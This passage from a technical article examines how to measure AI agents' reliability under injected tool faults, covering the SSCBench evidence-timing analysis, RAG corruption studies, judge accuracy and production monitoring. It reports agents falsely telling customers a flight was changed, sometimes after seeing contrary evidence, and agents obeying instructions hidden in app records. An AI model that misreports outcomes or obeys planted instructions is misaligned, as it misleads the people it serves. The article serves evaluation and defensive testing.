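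Excluding runs in which no fault occurred changes what the result measures. Iannillo and colleagues found 55 such runs among their 450 faulted runs (12.2%). In 29 of these the agent called no tool, and in the other 26 the injector had selected an intermittent fault that never fired. Excluding the 55 runs raises the measured drop in task completion from 60% to 67%. Both figures are useful. The 60% figure measures the effect of giving an agent unreliable tools, including when it doesn't use them, and the 67% figure measures the effect when a fault occurs.

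The 55 runs can't serve as a control group, however, because many of them ended up in that group through the agent's own actions. Their fault-free partners also scored lower than the other fault-free runs (7.61 out of 10, compared with 8.15), so the groups differed even without injected faults.

Whether a planted text reaches the agent also depends on where the agent looks. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) planted misleading messages and records in a simulated set of everyday apps. In one task, the user wants a new password for a payment app, and an email from an acquaintance asks for a different one. When all the hazards were present, requests like this reached the agent in 77.4% of runs, averaged over 16 models, compared with 56.0% for instructions hidden in records.

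Agents obeyed the hidden instructions in 10.2% of all runs, but in 19.5% of the runs in which they had read them. The lower figure includes runs in which agents never saw the instructions and so could not have obeyed them. Models that did better on the clean tasks also came across more of the hidden instructions, so a rate calculated over all runs can make weaker models look more careful than they are.

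### Faults that change nothing

A fault can fire and still make no difference. One fault in *When Agentic Executions Fail* sends a call to the wrong tool, so the researchers made sure that this tool behaved differently from the right one. Otherwise the log would show a fault where nothing had gone wrong. Before collecting data, Kraishan tested the injector on every task and confirmed that clean runs contained no faults, that each fault fired exactly once, and that a corrupted value differed from the real one without altering the environment itself.

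A planted fault could make a task easier. Lia and Dipta add records to the apps, and an added record might satisfy one of the task's requirements. So they checked that an agent that did nothing would still fail all 3,678 versions of their tasks.

*In RAG We Trust?* shows how much such checks can matter. Its author, Iliano Fasolino, replaced his earlier results after finding that the measurement was faulty. A small Llama model answered factual questions from three retrieved passages, zero to three of which were meant to be corrupt. To corrupt a passage, simple rules swapped a name (Madrid for Paris), changed a number, or inserted a word such as "never".

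In the earlier version, the model answered every question twice, once from the clean passages and once from the set meant for corruption. Fasolino called a run "fooled" if the first answer was correct and the second was not. When no passage was corrupted, both answers came from identical text, yet 9.5% of runs counted as fooled. Corrupting one passage raised the rate only to 15.0%, so most of the apparent damage at that level occurred without corruption. In the current version, the rate rises from 0.4% without corruption to 35.7%, 54.0% and 72.0% with one, two and three corrupted passages, and ordinary variation can't explain so large a difference.

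The current version also counts the corruption that occurred instead of the corruption requested. A rule that changes numbers has no effect on a passage without numbers, and number changes reached the full requested amount in only 6% of cases.

This undermined the earlier version's claim that swapped names did more harm than changed numbers or negations, and Fasolino withdrew it. Over three independent draws, the fooled rates did not distinguish the three rules, and he could not give each rule the same amount of corruption for a fair comparison. He also withdrew advice about retrieving more passages from more varied sources, because every test had used exactly three passages.

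Another early finding looks doubtful for the same reason. Number changes fooled the model in 10.2% of runs with zero or one corrupted passage, and in 26.5% of runs with two. This difference may have arisen because the rule often changed nothing when the experimenter requested one changed passage, rather than because two sound passages could outweigh a false one, as the earlier version suggested.

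### Wrong answers that do not repeat the falsehood

An answer can count as fooled because the model adopted the falsehood, refused to answer, or made a different mistake. Fasolino measured adoption separately, by looking for the planted content in the answer. The fooled rate kept rising as he corrupted more of the three passages, but adoption peaked in the middle of the range and fell when all three were corrupt, because the model refused more often. The 72.0% would therefore be a badly wrong estimate of how often the model adopted the falsehood.

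Overall, the model repeated 15.2% of the substituted names and numbers and 1.1% of the inserted negations. The 1.1% figure is too low because the program checked only for an explicit negation and would miss an answer that expressed the reversed fact in other words.

A refusal also doesn't show that the model detected a falsehood. The model was instructed to answer only from the passages, and it refused in all 147 runs where they were off-topic. It could evidently answer many of the questions without them, because it scored higher with no passages than with clean ones. Most answers that adopted a falsehood also contained a phrase that the program counted as a refusal, so the two categories overlap.

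These results come from one small, compressed model and 37 different questions, and nobody compared the automatic labels with human judgements. The results are more useful as an example of how to check an injector than as estimates of how often models accept false passages.

### What counts as counterevidence

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to change a flight. The injector blocks the change, but the tool still replies that it succeeded. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only then looks up the reservation, which shows the old flight. In another, the agent looks up the reservation first, sees the old flight, and still tells the customer that the flight has changed. The agent makes the same false statement in both runs, but it had evidence against the statement beforehand only in the second.

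*SSCBench* is a benchmark for telling such runs apart. Its researchers use the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench and define in advance what would refute each injected falsehood. Something the agent reads counts as counterevidence only if it meets five conditions:

- Its source has at least as much authority on the fact as the source of the falsehood.
- It concerns the same thing, such as the same reservation.
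- It concerns the same state or request. A reservation read before the attempted change can't show whether the change worked.
- The injector has not altered it to agree with the falsehood.
- Together with what the agent has been told about the task and its tools, it is enough to contradict the falsehood.

The last condition is easy to overlook because a researcher who knows the database can see the error at once, while the agent may have read a relevant page and still have no proof. In one of the retail faults, for example, the injector changes the option recorded for an item in an order. A product page lists the options that exist, but the agent can use it to refute the false one only after establishing which product variant the customer ordered.

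The researchers then find two steps in each run. *E* is the step at which the agent has received all the counterevidence it needs, and *S* is the first step after the fault at which a message or action depends on the affected fact. There are three possibilities:

- *E* comes before *S*, so the evidence was there in time.
- *E* comes after *S*, so it was too late to prevent the first use.
- *E* never occurs, because the agent never received enough evidence.

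Looking up a fact to check it doesn't count as using it, but making a correct or cautious statement about it does. Counting such statements lets the researchers find *S* the same way whether or not the agent adopted the falsehood.

The study included a case only if a normal sequence of tool calls could be shown to reveal the contradiction before the first use, and it tested an agent on a case only after the agent had solved the clean version. It covered five models and 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults. The fault took effect in 1,189 of 1,191 runs, which largely settles whether it reached the agent.

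### The flight that was never changed

The main analysis of the blocked flight change uses 141 runs, one per model and case. The table shows when the agent saw the unchanged reservation, relative to when it first used the false confirmation.

| Model | Runs | Before | After | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
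| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| All | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 |

Agents adopted the falsehood in 101 of the 141 runs. In 17 of these runs they saw the counterevidence before they first used the falsehood, in 27 they saw it afterwards, and in 57 they never saw it.

All 84 agents that lacked the evidence when they first used the confirmation adopted the falsehood, because they had no reason to doubt a tool that reported success. Of the 57 that had the evidence in time, only 17 adopted it, a rate of 30% compared with 72% overall. At least 13 of those 17 runs came from DeepSeek Flash, so the 30% rate mostly describes one model.

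DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to look up the reservation in any run, and it adopted the falsehood every time. Without the lookup it had no evidence to ignore, so the experiment can't show that it ignores evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna always looked up the reservation before using the result, and it adopted the falsehood once.

The timing can also vary for the same model and case. The researchers repeated runs with three of the models and found that the timing category changed between repetitions in 11 of 89 groups. They therefore recommend determining the timing category separately for every run, because showing that the evidence was available somewhere isn't enough.

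### When the contradiction is in the same message

Another fault moves the return date of a trip to before the outward flight. The outward date is still in the same tool result, but agents adopted the false return date in all 149 runs. This is much stronger evidence against them than the 101 adoptions of the false confirmation, because they could have detected the error by comparing the two dates, without looking anything up.

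Even so, an agent may not notice evidence that is in view. The 149 runs show that the agents failed to make a simple comparison, possibly without noticing a conflict. Showing that an agent recognised the conflict and went ahead anyway requires other evidence, such as its written reasoning. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, models sometimes mentioned the correct value in their reasoning before giving the false one.

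The kind of contradiction matters too. A third fault changed the recorded payment type but left the payment's identifier, which indicated the true type, in the same result. Agents adopted the false type in 89 of 150 runs (59%).

### Removing the cue to check

The researchers also tested how far the blocked-change result depended on the tools' design. They removed a cue in the original setup that prompted agents to reread the reservation, then repeated 115 runs with four of the models. Agents reread the reservation in 18 runs, down from 61, and saw the counterevidence in time in none, down from 54. Adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115.

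The models and the injected falsehood were the same in both versions, so an adoption rate of 66% or 100% depends on the agent's tools as well as the agent. A difference in rates between two benchmarks may largely reflect how strongly their tools encourage checking. Developers may also be able to prevent some of these errors by changing a tool, without changing the model.

In a further test, the researchers altered the authoritative record to agree with the falsehood, so that nothing could refute it. Agents then adopted the false confirmation in all 56 runs, up from 47, and the false retail option in all 25, up from 22. The original rate of 47 in 56 was not far below the rate when nothing could refute the falsehood.

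### How well judges recover adoption and its timing

Identifying these events by hand is slow. Three people independently labelled 120 of the faulted runs, with a fourth to settle disagreements, and they agreed almost perfectly on whether the agent had adopted the falsehood (a kappa of 0.97). The researchers then compared several automatic methods with these labels, scoring adoption by F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

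| Method | F1 for adoption | Exact step of first reliance on the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the transcript, tool descriptions and company policy | 0.64 | 34% |
| The same judge, also told what would refute the falsehood | 0.82 | 49% |
| AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing agent failures, given the same explanation | 0.82 | 51% |
| Program that looks for violations of patterns in the clean database | 0.77 | 0% |

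An F1 of 0.82 is lower than the 0.85 a judge would score by always answering "adopted", because adoption occurred in 88 of the 120 runs.

The judges tended to detect that something had gone wrong, whether or not the agent had adopted the fault. The better-informed judge wrongly reported adoption in 16 of the 20 runs it assessed where the agent met the fault but did not adopt it, compared with only 5 of 32 clean runs. A developer who checked such a judge only on clean runs would greatly overestimate its reliability.

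Errors in timing can distort the conclusions further. AgentRx found 93% of adoptions when the evidence had arrived in time and 90% when it had arrived late, but only 9% when it had never arrived. A study that relied on AgentRx would miss most of the cases in which the agent never received the evidence, and would therefore overstate how often agents believe falsehoods despite the evidence.

Automated labeling can still work if it starts from a precise description of each fault. The benchmark's procedure collects every later mention of the affected fact, then interprets each one using the fault's definition and counterevidence. It matched the human labels for adoption in 111 of 120 runs and for the timing category in 66 of 70.

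### What a drop in the score can prove

A drop in the score shows an effect of the fault if the fault reached the agent and changed something relevant, and ordinary variation can't explain the drop. What more a researcher can claim depends on the evidence the agent had. For the blocked flight change, some claims are much better supported than others.

| Claim about the agent | What the run has to show | Runs that show it |
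|---|---|---|
| It passed on or acted on the falsehood | Adoption | 101 |
| It did so, and saw counterevidence at some point | Adoption, with evidence before or after first use | 44 |
| It did so despite having the evidence | Adoption, with evidence before first use | 17 |

A source score would penalize the false statement in all 101 runs, whether the agent ignored the reservation or never saw it. A delivered-context score may not distinguish these cases either, because the tool's reply supports the false statement in both.

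The researcher can instead calculate the source drop separately for runs where the evidence came before the agent first used the bad data, after that, or never. If the evidence never came, the drop measures the harm from the bad data and perhaps a failure to check. Only runs where it came before first use can show that the agent disregarded it, so an experiment without such runs can't test for this.

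The score also depends on which message it covers. Of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged reservation too late, 26 no longer maintained the false claim at the end of the run. A score for the final reply alone could therefore look good even though the agent had already told the customer that the flight was changed. Of the 17 agents that saw the evidence in time, 14 still maintained the false claim at the end. These figures don't show whether agents undid any actions they had taken because of the false claim. Finding that out requires checking the bookings.

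Sorting runs by when the evidence arrived is weaker than an experiment, even when the timing is established. Agents that reread a reservation may be more careful in other ways, so the gap between 30% and 100% adoption may not come entirely from the evidence. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that anyone who blames a failure on something earlier in a run should test that explanation by restarting the agent from the same point with only that part of its history changed.

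Finished records can be misleading. In one collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services, but 84.6% of the classified tasks delivered the attack that way. The first figure therefore does not show that agents trust such responses too much. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the data showed no clear difference between services and local files.

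A run restarted from a saved state can differ from the original if the state omits the position in the random number sequence that decides when tools fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, then restored them and continued with a fixed program in place of an agent. The restored states matched the saved ones byte for byte, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. Five restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing the copies would not have exposed the problem. When they also saved the random number position, every continuation matched the original.

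The final grade was the same in every case, so a pass/fail test would not have detected the difference either. Because the experiment didn't use a language model, it doesn't show how much such a mismatch would change an agent's behaviour.

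## Using the comparison before release and in production

In production, nobody reruns a customer's refund request with intact tools, so there is no clean run for comparison. Often there is no authoritative source either, because if a program could reliably look up the correct return limit, the agent would normally be using it already. A live monitor can therefore usually compute only the delivered-context score, using the logged text that reached the agent. An agent that repeats a false 90-day limit from that text gets 4/4. The checks that Kaynar and colleagues ran on answers before accepting them have the same limitation.

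AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service for scoring agents. A table in AWS's *Batch evaluation* lists ground truth (known correct answers) as "Not supported" for live traffic, although developers can supply it in tests they start themselves. ServiceNow's *Reference for agentic evaluations* recommends ground truth for measuring accuracy but doesn't require it for groundedness. An example in AWS's *class BuiltinEvaluator* nevertheless applies a correctness evaluator to live traffic. Without a reference answer, a model judging correctness can use only the conversation and its training data, which is unlikely to include a particular shop's current return limit.

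Microsoft's Foundry platform uses the same evaluators in tests and in production. *Generally Available*, a post on Microsoft's blog (skohlmeier, 2026), says this makes the scores directly comparable. The calculation is the same, but only a test can ensure that the retrieved documents are intact.

The live score can still reveal an agent that guesses when data is missing, but a few guesses may not show up in the average. AWS's *Evaluation types* gives the example of scoring 10% of sessions. Suppose a shop has 10,000 sessions a day, a fault affects 1% of them, and the score falls by 0.50 in those sessions. At a 10% rate, the monitor scores 1,000 sessions, about ten of them faulted, so the average falls by 0.005. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, the margin of error is 0.012, and the fall is too small to detect. Looking at individual low-scoring sessions, or at each tool separately,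 gives a better chance of finding the problem.

In *Chaos Engineering Has a Blind Spot. Agentic AI Lives in It*, an opinion piece on the developer site DZone, Patil (2026) recounts what a manager at EZContacts told her about the company's support chatbot. It had 99.99% uptime after a round of fault injection, but three days later it was answering 7% of return-policy questions incorrectly. The manager blamed the search step, which had begun to favour faster, less precise matches. The article gives no data to support the 7% figure, and Patil holds a patent on a related testing method, so the anecdote is only an illustration.

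The monitor she proposes might not have helped. It measures the share of an answer's words that appear in the retrieved documents, then subtracts 0.05 for each hedging phrase, such as "not sure". If the search returned the wrong policy, the chatbot would have scored high for repeating it and lost points for expressing doubt.

### Replaying recorded tasks

A team can recreate the missing clean run in staging, a copy of the system that no customer uses. The team records live tasks and replays them there twice, first with intact data and then with a fault, much as AgentCheck does.

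*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a program that records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. On replay, the developer chooses which of these to run again and which to take from the record. In one test incident, a request for about $1,000 of trading led a tool to sell 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The replay took the first model call from the record and ran the corrected tool, which blocked the sale. If the tool's result had also come from the record, the test would have failed even though the tool had been corrected.

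To test faithfulness, the developer would replay everything before the fault from the record, alter the tool result, and run the model live from there. Recording takes 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per call. A replay entirely from the record needs no model calls, but it can't show how the model responds to a fault. The live part costs money because it calls the model. With 100 tasks, four faults and four runs per condition, a team needs 1,600 faulted runs and 400 clean ones. Recordings can also contain personal data, so the program removes sensitive values before saving the recording.

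*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a recording does not reveal behaviour that was already wrong when it was made. If the tool returned an outdated limit that day, the supposedly clean run contains the false value too, and the measured drop will be too small. Someone therefore has to check the recorded data against the source first. A replay can also fail for reasons unrelated to the fault. To guard against this, *VERSE* (2026) replayed each solved task unchanged and injected a fault only if the replay succeeded.

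Recordings also cover only what happened. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to their corrected tools, and their tests caught 51. No test built from the same recordings could have caught another 110, because the recorded input never reached the changed code or the change made no difference to the decision. Their benchmark has only six short incidents with simulated models. Tools that depend on a clock or a database may also give different answers when rerun. For example, a tool that checks whether a return is still in time may give a different answer next week.

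### Asking questions with known answers

A team can also send its own test questions through the live system, with its real tools and current documents. AWS's *Dataset evaluations* describes running a deployed agent on prepared scenarios with expected responses. Microsoft treats scheduled runs on test data, which are meant to detect drift, as separate from scoring a sample of live traffic. If a shop asks about its return limit every hour and the answer changes from 30 days to 90, the source score falls at the next hourly check. Repeating test questions works well for errors in a policy that applies to every customer, such as the one in Patil's anecdote.

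The team also knows which record each question depends on, so it can check whether the agent read that record. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives an example in which two judges scored an answer at 0.85 or higher although the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. A program that checked what the agent had retrieved scored the same answer at zero.

Each test question costs as much as a customer's request. The team needs test accounts, so that a question about refunds doesn't move real money, and it has to update the expected answers whenever the policy changes. The main blind spot is any record the questions don't touch. If a fault has damaged a share *q* of customer records, and the team asks about *n* of them chosen at random, the chance of including at least one damaged record is

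1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If 1% of records are damaged, 50 questions have about a 40% chance of involving at least one damaged record, and it takes about 300 questions to raise that chance to 95%. The chance may be lower for questions about test accounts, because a fault in real customers' records may not affect test accounts at all.

### Comparing independent sources

If two sources disagree about the same fact, at least one is wrong or out of date. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (González and Díaz, 2026) uses this to audit document collections. A language model extracts facts from each document in the form (document, entity, attribute, value), such as (returns page, standard order, return limit, 30 days). A program then groups the facts by entity and attribute, flags any group in which two documents give different values, and names the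 documents. In several of the paper's tests, the retrieved passages contradicted each other although the final answer was correct, so a test that checked only the answer would have missed the contradiction.

This method doesn't need a known right answer, but it can't determine which document is right. It also requires a model to read the whole collection, and to read again when documents change. The matching ignores capitals and accents but is otherwise literal, so "Spain" and "Kingdom of Spain" count as different entities, and "30 days" and "one month" would count as a conflict. A fact that appears in only one document can't conflict with another, so a collection of private customer records could get a nearly perfect consistency score and still be full of errors.

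A live monitor can check single answers in a similar way, for example by comparing the refund amount with the payment provider's record. This requires an extra lookup and adds some delay. It works only if the two sources don't use the same copy of the data.

### A release decision

In an invented example, a shop has two candidate versions of its agent, A and B. Both score 0.94 on clean runs. Under injected faults, A scores 0.81 against the authoritative source and B scores 0.66, so their drops are 0.13 and 0.28. The shop had decided to allow a drop of up to 0.20, so A passes and the shop holds B back. It would have had no reason to prefer either version from the clean scores alone.

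With 50 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.30, the margin is 0.08, so A's drop could be as large as 0.21 and B's as small as 0.20. With 100 tasks the margin is 0.06, which puts A's interval (0.07 to 0.19) below the limit and B's (0.22 to 0.34) above it. Patil quotes a rule of thumb that a system should stay within 3 to 5 percent of its baseline over at least 50 outputs. With scores this variable, 50 outputs are too few to detect such a small change.

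The limit should depend on how much harm the extra errors would do. Suppose the agent gives 1,000 answers a day with four claims each, and faults affect 5% of them. A drop of 0.20 then adds

1,000 × 0.05 × 4 × 0.20 = 40

claims a day that the source doesn't support. A shop might accept 40 errors about return postage, but a pharmacy shouldn't accept 40 errors about doses. The 5% is a guess, because silent faults leave no error in the logs, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with higher values.

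Besides a limit on the drop, the shop needs a minimum score and a minimum coverage, because an agent with a low clean score, or one that refuses to answer after every fault, can also have a small drop.

The average also hides which faults did the damage. Suppose the shop injected four types of fault equally often, with these results.

| Fault | A: source score | A: drop | B: source score | B: drop |
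|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Access refused | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Truncated result | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Plausible false value | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Agent A handles failed tools well but often repeats false values. If half of the injected faults had been false values, its average would have been 0.71 and it would have failed too. A live monitor is also least likely to detect this weakness. If agent B loses points by guessing after a timeout, the monitor has a chance of detecting that. This is a good reason to set a stricter limit before release for silent faults, such as false values, than for loud ones, such as timeouts. Each fault type then needs enough tasks of its own, since 25 would give a margin of error of 0.12.

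### What the Strands and AWS tools score

Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing* describes ready-made faults that make a tool time out or return an error, shorten its result, remove fields from it, or corrupt its values. The software can also add a fault-free copy of every test case. Developers can raise the share of corrupted values in steps from 0% to 100% to see at what point the agent fails. But the software corrupts values with "garbage data", which an agent may easily recognise as wrong. To test a plausible false limit, a developer would have to add it another way, for example by putting it in a test database.

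The three evaluators supplied for these tests grade how clearly the agent reports a failure, how much of the goal it achieves and how well it tries to recover, but none of them measures faithfulness. The evaluators for reporting and recovery give 0.5 when no failure occurs, so an agent that explains a failure perfectly goes from 0.5 to 1.0 and appears to improve under faults. Subtracting the faulted score from the clean one therefore makes sense only for goal completion, where an agent that repeats a false deadline may still get a full score.

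Developers can add other evaluators to the same experiment. Strands Agents' *Evaluators* lists one for faithfulness and one for correctness, which can compare an answer with a reference. The faithfulness evaluator gives a delivered-context score, and the correctness evaluator comes closer to a source score if the reference is the original record. Strands Agents can also insert made-up citations into a finished answer. This is an easy way to test the judge, which should give the altered answer a lower faithfulness score, but it doesn't test the agent.

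AWS's broader guidance, *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, covers failed tools and models, failed coordination between agents, and disruptions to the business process, such as a late approval or a changed data format. AWS recommends running failure tests after every change in behaviour, blocking releases that handle failures worse than before, and adding a test after each incident. It also warns about systems that appear healthy in monitoring but deliver wrong or incomplete results.

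However, the guidance uses pass rates and doesn't require a faithfulness score, so a team could follow it with tests that only check whether the agent completed the task. Output containing a false deadline would pass those tests.

AWS's evaluation service could support the full comparison. Developers can supply reference answers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026), so a team could submit its clean and faulted runs as two batches with the same reference answers. The summary contains only averages, but AWS also logs the details of each session, which the team could use to calculate the drop for each task.

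### Finding the step where the fault entered

A trace is a record of each step in a run, with its inputs, outputs and timing. If an answer contains the false 90-day limit, a developer can search the trace for the first place where "90" appears. If it first appears in a tool result, the fault lies in the tool or in the data behind it. If it first appears in the model's own text, the agent probably made the number up. This doesn't work for a wrong total, which may not appear in any tool result. The developer then has to compare the rows the agent received with those in a clean run.

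skohlmeier claims that a trace shows "exactly where the failure occurred". The results of *When Agentic Executions Fail* are less encouraging. The researchers gave language models 250 unlabelled traces of faulted runs. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, named the right fault type in 24.8% of them, compared with about 9% for random guessing. Where a fault had a specific location, it named the right component 31% of the time, and both type and component 22% of the time.

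DeepSeek had the right fault type among its first three guesses in 24 of 25 cases of outright tool failure, but in only 4 of 25 cases where the fault had corrupted a tool's output. Adding a clean trace of the same task helped smaller models recognise some faults, raising one model's success with oversized responses by 55 percentage points, but it made them 5 to 15 points worse with corrupted outputs. These models had to diagnose a run without being told which claim was wrong, so a developer who starts from a known false claim has an easier task.

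Traces are also long, with half containing more than about 108,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Reducing each step to one line cut the cost of diagnosing all 275 traces, including 25 without faults, from $16.45 to $1.91, with similar accuracy. But each line includes only a short preview of the step's output, so it could omit a false value that appears later in the output.

In staging, the developer knows where the fault was injected. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* describes llmmas-otel, a tool that marks the fault in the trace and keeps the rest in the same format as a clean trace, so a developer can compare the two side by side. The paper tests the tool only with delays. In ChatDev, a team of software-writing agents, delaying one message by a second lengthened runs by 59 seconds on average, but the median was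 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average. The tool doesn't yet compare traces automatically, and production traces have no fault label to start from.
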